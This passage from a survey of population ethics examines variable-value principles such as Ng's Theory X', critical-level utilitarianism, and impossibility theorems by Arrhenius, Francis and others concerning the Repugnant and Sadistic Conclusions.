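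It is also unclear how to choose the value of k. Blackorby and colleagues object that a principle of this kind requires numerical definitions of "small" and "large" populations. They find it hard to see how to choose these definitions without considering how many people the solar system or the universe could support, and doing that would confuse what is valuable with what is possible.

Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, try to settle the matter by appealing to a particular case. They imagine a long and splendid future and ask whether adding one more person with an excellent life by present standards, such as a happy professor in a rich country, would make human history as a whole worse. They expect most readers to say no. They assume 120 billion past lives with an average utility of 1, a billion excellent present-day lives at 2,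 and a trillion future lives at 10. The professor's life, at 2, is far below the overall average of about 9.

Spears and Stefánsson's dampening function is 1 − e^(−n/α), which is a constant multiple of Ng's f with k = e^(−1/α), so it ranks populations the same way. α must be at least about 2.35 trillion for the extra professor not to make things worse, which puts k within about 4 × 10⁻¹³ of 1. They apply this value to ten billion very well-off people and ask how many people with 1% as much utility each would be better. The total principle requires more than a trillion. The calibrated version of X' requires 1.30 trillion, only 30% more. A second variable-value principle, which gives the most weight to the worst off, requires 1.13 trillion. They conclude that anyone who finds the total principle repugnant should find these rankings repugnant too.

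A defender of X' could deny that Mere Addition applies to the professor. Ng promised to keep Mere Addition only where newcomers are not much worse off than others and the population is not very large, but the professor has less than a quarter of the average utility in a population of over a trillion. The defender must then say that a life most of us would be glad to have makes the world worse, simply because people in later centuries will live even better. Spears and Stefánsson mention another possible reply, which is to limit how much any one life can contribute to the value of an outcome. The future lives would then count for less, and the professor would no longer lower the average so much. But some very large gains to people who are already well off would not make the outcome any better.

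### Hermits, distant strangers and a fixed critical level

The philosopher James Hudson used Parfit's Egyptology objection against compromises between the total and average principles, and it applies to X' too. In Sider's retelling, someone creates a hermit who has a life worth living and never meets anyone, and whether this makes the world better or worse depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Under X', it also depends on the *number* of Egyptians, which affects how close f already is to its limit.

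When a choice leaves a large background population unaffected, X' ranks the outcomes almost as if each life counted for its utility minus the background population's average utility. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) proved in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the average principle comes to agree with this ranking as the background population grows. X' does too, because its f hardly changes once the population is large. In the earlier example of a hundred people at 100, a newcomer already needed 99.97 utils, close to the average of 100.

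The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson had proposed critical-level utilitarianism, a principle of this form, in 1984. It fixes the amount in advance at a critical level c, so the value of a population is the sum of (u − c) over everyone in it. If c is 10, a life at 1 util counts as −9, and adding more such lives makes the outcome worse. Any positive c therefore blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. The Egyptians' welfare no longer affects whether adding a person is good, and adding a miserable person never makes an outcome better. Like X', the principle satisfies Non-Antiegalitarianism and gives up Mere Addition.

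It also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. With c at 10, adding a hundred people at 5 utils lowers the value by 500, while adding one person at −40 lowers it by only 50. Even with no existing population, the theory ranks a world of only the person at −40 above a world of only the hundred people, whose lives are worth living. X' never gives this second result, because a population with a positive average always has a positive score.

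Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, describes a dilemma over where to set the critical level. If it is low, a large enough population living just above it is better than any given population of excellent lives, which is almost as repugnant as the original conclusion. If it is high, adding people with quite good lives counts as a loss, and the Sadistic Conclusion becomes more severe.

Blackorby and colleagues accept the Sadistic Conclusion so that they can ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. They reply that if some available outcome has an average above the critical level, the principle never ranks a world of miserable lives as best. This is a fair answer to the Sadistic Conclusion as they define it, which compares whole worlds, but it doesn't answer Arrhenius's version, which is about additions to an existing population. Suppose a thousand people have 100 utils each and the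 only options are to add the hundred people at 5 or the one at −40. The average is far above 10 either way, but the principle still ranks adding the person at −40 as better.

### Would another formula do better?

In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) show that, for a very wide class of principles, replacing Ng's geometric series with another dampening function would not avoid these results. The class contains every principle that ranks perfectly equal populations by f(n)(a − c), where a is everyone's utility, c is a fixed reference level, and f is any positive function of population size n that never falls as n grows. In X', c is zero and f is Ng's series, while in critical-level utilitarianism f(n) is n.

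This does not cover unequal populations, so they add a condition, the limit property. If more and more people at one level join a fixed group, the whole population must eventually rank between an equal population slightly above that level and one slightly below it, so the inequality due to the original group eventually stops mattering. They prove that any principle in the class that has this property and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must violate Mere Addition and imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

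For principles like X', the proof of the Sadistic Conclusion generalises the example of the million happy people. If c is zero, such a principle can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only if f has an upper limit. Take a happy population so large that f is already close to that limit. Adding one miserable person barely changes the population's value. Adding an enormous number of people at a lower but still positive level brings its value close to that of an equally large population living entirely at the lower level, because f can rise too little to make up for the loss. Adding the miserable person is therefore better. If c is positive, adding enough happy people below c to a large and very happy population can lower it to a level that counts as negative, which adding one miserable person cannot do.

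Some principles avoid this result because they lack the limit property. One is Sider's GV, which violates Non-Antiegalitarianism. Another ranks populations solely by the utility of their worst-off member. It avoids the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions and satisfies Non-Antiegalitarianism. But it implies that a billion people at utility 100 and one person at utility 1 are no better than a billion and one people at utility 1, which is hard to believe.

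Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs a principle outside this class that also avoids both conclusions. It adds two terms. The first increases with the sum of everyone's utility, optionally weighted in favour of the worse off, but never exceeds a fixed limit. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's utility, which is high only when everyone is doing well and which Sakamoto sets to zero if anyone's utility is zero or less. A huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living has a low geometric mean, and the limit on the first term prevents the population's size from making up for this.

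The weakness is in the second term. As Sakamoto acknowledges, adding a single person with a neutral life to a very happy population reduces the geometric mean to zero and may greatly lower the value of the whole. If two populations each include one neutral life, the principle ranks them by the first term alone, the weighted sum. Ten billion people at 100 plus one at 0 are therefore worse than some vast number of people at 0.01 plus one at 0.

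## Later impossibility theorems

People who never accepted Mere Addition can accept Ng's proof without changing their views. Later authors first formalized his result, then looked for conditions that even these people would find hard to deny.

### From Ng's argument to formal results

Arrhenius credits Blackorby and Donaldson with a formal version of a result similar to Ng's, published in 1991 in *Social Choice and Welfare*. Erik Carlson discussed mere addition and two trilemmas of population ethics in a 1998 paper. Arrhenius notes that Carlson expressed some doubt there that the Sadistic Conclusion is unacceptable.

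Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, reached the Repugnant Conclusion by a different route, lowering the quality of life in small steps. The argument starts with a large number of people who have the best lives we know of. Enough lives just below that level would be better. Kitcher assumes that if lives are too poor for any number of them to outweigh the original population, then no number of them has positive value. Suppose that enough lives at some level Q would be better than the original population. Lives one small step below Q can't be so bad that no number of them has positive value, so enough of them would also be better than the original population. The argument continues down to lives barely worth living.

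Kitcher supports the last assumption partly by claiming that adding such poor lives to a world of best lives makes it worse. In claiming this he rejects Mere Addition, so his argument works against others who reject it. But the assumption is strong. Someone could hold that a drab life has a little positive value and that these small values never add up to enough.

### Arrhenius's theorem of 2000

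Arrhenius dropped Mere Addition and weakened Non-Antiegalitarianism. His theorem combines three conditions that a ranking should satisfy with three conclusions that it should avoid.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the one with the better-off people is better. |
| Addition Principle | If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off. |
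| Minimal Non-Extreme Priority | There is a number n such that adding n excellent lives and one life slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living. |
| No Repugnant Conclusion | Some equal population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. |
| No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | An equal population is at least as good as an unequal one of the same size with a lower, positive average. |
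| No Sadistic Conclusion | Adding people with positive utility is never worse than adding people with negative utility. |

No complete and transitive ranking meets all six conditions. In the proof, suppose that excellent lives are at 100 utils and that lives at 4, 3, 2 and 1 utils are all barely worth living. Let A be a population of p people at 100 utils that is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Let q be a number for which Minimal Non-Extreme Priority holds, and let m be any number greater than 98(p + q).

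The first half of the proof compares adding q + 1 people at 4 utils to A with adding a much larger group of m + q people at 3 utils. Adding the larger group brings the average below 4, so a population of the same total size with everyone at 4 utils is at least as good as A with the larger group. But A is at least as good as that equal population, because everyone in the equal population has a life barely worth living. By transitivity, A alone is at least as good as A with the larger group.

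Arrhenius runs Ng's argument in reverse, starting by denying Ng's conclusion that the levelled population E is better than A. If A is at least as good as E, and E is at least as good as A+, then A is at least as good as A+. Under Ng's own levelling principle, E is strictly better than A+, so A would also be strictly better than A+, and Mere Addition would be false. Arrhenius accepts that adding the extra people is no improvement, and asks what else follows.

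Suppose adding the smaller group, at 4 utils, were worse than adding the larger one, at 3. The result would then be worse than A alone, so adding the smaller group would be bad. By the Addition Principle, adding the larger and worse-off group would be at least as bad, which contradicts the supposition. So adding the smaller group is at least as good as adding the larger one.

The second half uses this result in a chain of five populations, each at least as good as the next.

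| Population | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|
| A, q more people at 100 and one person just below zero | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| A and q + 1 people at 4 | The first half of the proof |
| A and m + q people at 3 | Dominance, which makes it strictly better |
| p + q + m people at 2 | No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
| A, q more people at 100 and m people at 1 | No Sadistic Conclusion, which leads back to the top row |

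Since one of the steps is strict, the population in the top row would have to be better than itself.

Every theory discussed so far has a flaw, usually that it implies one of the three conclusions. Ranking populations by their worst-off member avoids all three, but it violates Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, because no number of excellent lives could make up for one life with welfare slightly below zero. Sakamoto's principle violates the same condition. For any n, the existing population could be so large and happy that adding n excellent lives would barely increase the first term, while adding one person with welfare below zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero.

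The proof also needs completeness. Without it, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion would mean only that A is at least as good as the drab populations *or incomparable to them*. Arrhenius doubts that welfare alone could give us reason to call populations incomparable, and he refers to a version of the theorem in his 1999 dissertation that doesn't assume completeness. If other values, such as liberty, cause the incomparability, he can restrict the theorem to populations that are equal in those values.

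### Smaller sacrifices and weaker non-sadism

The levelling in this proof is harsh, as it is in Ng's. The people of A fall from 100 utils to 4 or 2, so someone who rejected Ng's levelling step can reject this one too. Arrhenius's later theorems involve much smaller sacrifices.

Arrhenius (2009) proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of five conditions, including the four described here. Egalitarian Dominance is Dominance restricted to cases where the better-off population is perfectly equal. Non-Elitism holds, roughly, that a small loss to one well-off person is worth accepting if enough worse-off people can rise to that person's new level. Under General Non-Extreme Priority, a small loss to even a badly off person is worth accepting if it raises enough people from lives barely worth living to very good ones. The Weak Quality Addition Condition rules out a version of the Very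 Repugnant Conclusion, in which a population of excellent lives is worse than one that combines lives of suffering with a great many lives barely worth living.

The fifth condition, Weak Non-Sadism, also appears in Arrhenius's favoured Sixth Theorem. It requires only that there be some number of sufficiently terrible lives whose addition is worse than adding any number of lives worth living. X' violates this condition, which is much weaker than avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion and which a defender of X' might want to keep even after accepting that conclusion. If the existing population is large and happy enough, adding a billion people in lifelong torment hardly lowers the average, while adding enough people at 1 util brings it close to 1. Critical-level utilitarianism also violates the condition, because adding enough people just below the critical level can lower the total by any amount.

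### The Additive Impossibility Result

The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that Weak Non-Sadism has less independent force than it seems to. If we avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by rejecting Mere Addition, we think that adding enough barely good lives to an excellent population A can make it worse than Z, a world in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Suppose that some terrible lives are added to A instead, and that A is so large that it has trillions of excellent lives for each terrible one. The resulting population is plausibly still not worse than Z. If so, adding the terrible lives was better than adding the barely good ones, and Weak Non-Sadism is false.

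The same doubt applies to Huemer's version of the proof, in which the original people gain when the newcomers arrive. If adding happy people can be bad, the original people's gain need not outweigh the badness of adding the newcomers.

Francis's Additive Impossibility Result compares the good and bad lives on their own. Its Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism Condition requires that, when nobody else exists, some population of terrible lives be worse than any population made up only of lives worth living. People can accept this whether or not they think that adding happy people sometimes makes an outcome worse.

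To balance this weaker premise, Francis strengthens the ban on repugnance. The Additive Anti-Repugnance Condition requires that some number of excellent lives be a better addition than any number of barely good lives accompanied by enough terrible ones, whoever else exists. Two more premises are General Non-Extreme Priority and General Non-Elitism, a close relative of Non-Elitism. The last two premises are structural. Acyclicity replaces transitivity and requires only that a chain of populations, each worse than the next, never return to its starting point. Finite Fine-Grainedness requires that a finite number of small steps connect any two levels of welfare.

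Francis derives a contradiction from a circle of four populations, each worse than the next:

1. Everyone has a life barely worth living.
2. Most of these people are slightly better off, but a minority have terrible lives.
3. Part of that minority remains, still with terrible lives, and a group with excellent lives replaces everyone else.
4. The people with excellent lives fall to a level below zero, and those with terrible lives rise slightly to the same level.

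Moving from 1 to 2 is an improvement because enough tiny gains outweigh the minority's losses. Additive Anti-Repugnance makes 3 better than 2. Moving from 3 to 4 is also an improvement, because a small gain for a large enough group of people with terrible lives outweighs the loss of every excellent life. But 1 is better than 4, because everyone in 1 has a life worth living and nobody in 4 does.

The move from 3 to 4 extends Ng's levelling below zero, and it is much harder to accept when imagined as a single change. In its defence, Francis argues that each application of General Non-Elitism involves only a small loss to one person so that many worse-off people can gain. He finds that too plausible to deny, and rejects Additive Anti-Repugnance instead.

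This leads him to accept a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He argues that anyone who accepts the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion should accept this one too, because enough tiny gains to people with barely good lives can outweigh terrible losses to a smaller group. If a drab world is better than A, then so is a slightly less drab world in which some people are in torment. Ng's total principle also implies this, so his defence of the original conclusion has to cover suffering as well as drab lives.

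### Are there always enough small steps?

General Non-Elitism allows only small losses, so it yields a large levelling only if a finite number of small losses can turn an excellent life into a drab or terrible one. Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, questioned whether the structure of welfare guarantees this. If it doesn't, lexical (or non-Archimedean) views become available. Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, defines these as views that hold that enough lives at a very high level would be better than any number at a very low positive level, or that make the corresponding claim about suffering, or both.

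Thornley (2021), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology*, grants that lexical views can satisfy all the conditions in Arrhenius's theorems. They also fit the common judgement that the composer Haydn's life is better than an oyster's faintly pleasant one, however long the oyster lives.

Kitcher had already suggested an escape of this kind from his own theorem. He proposed measuring each life by two numbers. The first is 1 or −1, depending on whether the life succeeds or fails in the things that matter, such as relationships and achievements. The second, from 0 to 100, measures trivial comforts, such as good digestion and light traffic. We rank two worlds by the sums of the first numbers and use the second only to break ties. No amount of trivial comfort can then make up for the loss of lives that succeed in what matters.

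Kitcher warned that this might be only a formal solution, and it has a serious problem. Everyone who fails in the important things lowers the first sum by 1, however comfortable they are. Adding two such people who have every comfort is therefore worse than adding one person with the worst life the formula can represent. If the comfortable lives are worth living, this is very close to the Sadistic Conclusion. A more careful lexical view could avoid the problem by giving these lives a small positive value.

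Francis defends Finite Fine-Grainedness with an argument about pain. Any good life could be changed step by step, each time by making one second of it slightly more painful or by extending it by one second. Each step makes only a small difference to the person's welfare, but enough of them would turn the life into an arbitrarily long period of torture, which would eventually be worse than any given finite life. A finite series of small steps would then lead from the best lives to the worst.

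Carlson (2022) replies that a little more pain can sometimes make a large difference. It might destroy a person's capacity for friendship, or the badness of pain might grow faster than its amount. Francis answers that the capacity for friendship fades gradually. If agony makes it impossible to enjoy a friend's company, slightly less agony makes it nearly impossible. And even if the badness of pain accelerates, sixty-four seconds of a given pain can't plausibly be twice as bad as sixty-three. This makes sudden drops in welfare look unlikely, though a lexical theorist could still insist that one of these small differences matters more than any quantity of lesser goods.

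Thornley replies by reworking Arrhenius's theorems for choices under risk, where outcomes have probabilities. We can ask one person to accept a tiny chance of a loss for the sake of many others, rather than a small but certain loss. The chance can be as small as we like, even if the levels of welfare on either side of the loss are far apart, so his reply doesn't depend on small differences in welfare. A lexical view must then either say that no benefit to any number of worse-off people justifies that tiny risk to one person, or give up another of the conditions. It can still satisfy the conditions of the original theorems when outcomes are certain, but nearly every real choice involves risk.

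### Repugnance with other people in the background

In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) question whether avoiding repugnance was ever a sensible requirement. The usual formal definitions compare two whole populations with nobody in common, but every real choice leaves some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died. They argue that if it is repugnant to create a vast drab population instead of a smaller excellent one, it is just as repugnant when the same ancestors lived in either case. They therefore count a ranking as repugnant if it places adding the drab population above adding the excellent one for any background population.

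By this standard, the average principle is repugnant too. Suppose that ten people live at −10 and we can add either a happy group of ten people at 9 or a drab group of 10,000 people at a millionth of a util. Adding the happy group raises the average to −0.5, while adding the drab group raises it to about −0.01. The average principle therefore favours the drab group, although its total utility is 0.01 and the happy group's is 90. The total principle makes the better choice here. Tarsney and Thomas show that when the background population is large enough and has a negative average, the average and variable-value principles can favour adding people with negative utility over adding happy people. In the example above, adding 10,000 people at −0.001 would also raise the average more than adding the ten at 9.

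The background population need not be miserable. If a hundred trillion people have 0.1 utils each, adding ten billion people at 100 raises the average to 0.11. The average rises further, to about 0.54, if the people added are instead ten billion at −100 and a hundred trillion at 1. Theory X' ranks the second outcome higher for any k, as the average principle does, because the population that includes the tormented people is both larger and better off on average.

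Spears and Budolfson prove a result that they describe as a generalisation of the three parts of Ng's theorem. They replace Mere Addition with a weak condition about equal populations, for example that a larger equal population at a higher positive level is better. Their counterpart of Non-Antiegalitarianism is in effect the limit property described earlier, under which a fixed group matters less and less as more people at one level join it. Any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies both conditions, and is indifferent to who the people are, implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion against some background population.

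Critical-level utilitarianism and ranking by the worst-off member both escape this result. Spears and Budolfson therefore extend the definition again, to include tiny benefits to people who exist either way. Suppose someone has a welfare level of −200. Ranking by the worst-off member favours creating a million people at −100 over creating a million at 100, if creating the miserable people also makes that one person very slightly better off. Spears and Budolfson conclude that if every plausible ranking implies something like this, repugnance can't be a reason to choose one ranking over another.

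A defender of X' could reply that the original intuition was about whole worlds, and that the value of adding people depends on who else exists. But then X' avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only in choices between entire histories, which nobody ever faces. Lexical views are in a stronger position because they reject an assumption of Spears and Budolfson's extended result. The assumption compares two populations of the same size. In one, everyone is equally well off, slightly above some level. In the other, nearly everyone is at that level and a fixed group is above it. The first is assumed to be better if the populations are large enough, however well off the fixed group is. A lexical view denies this when the people in the fixed group have excellent lives and everyone else's life is barely worth living.
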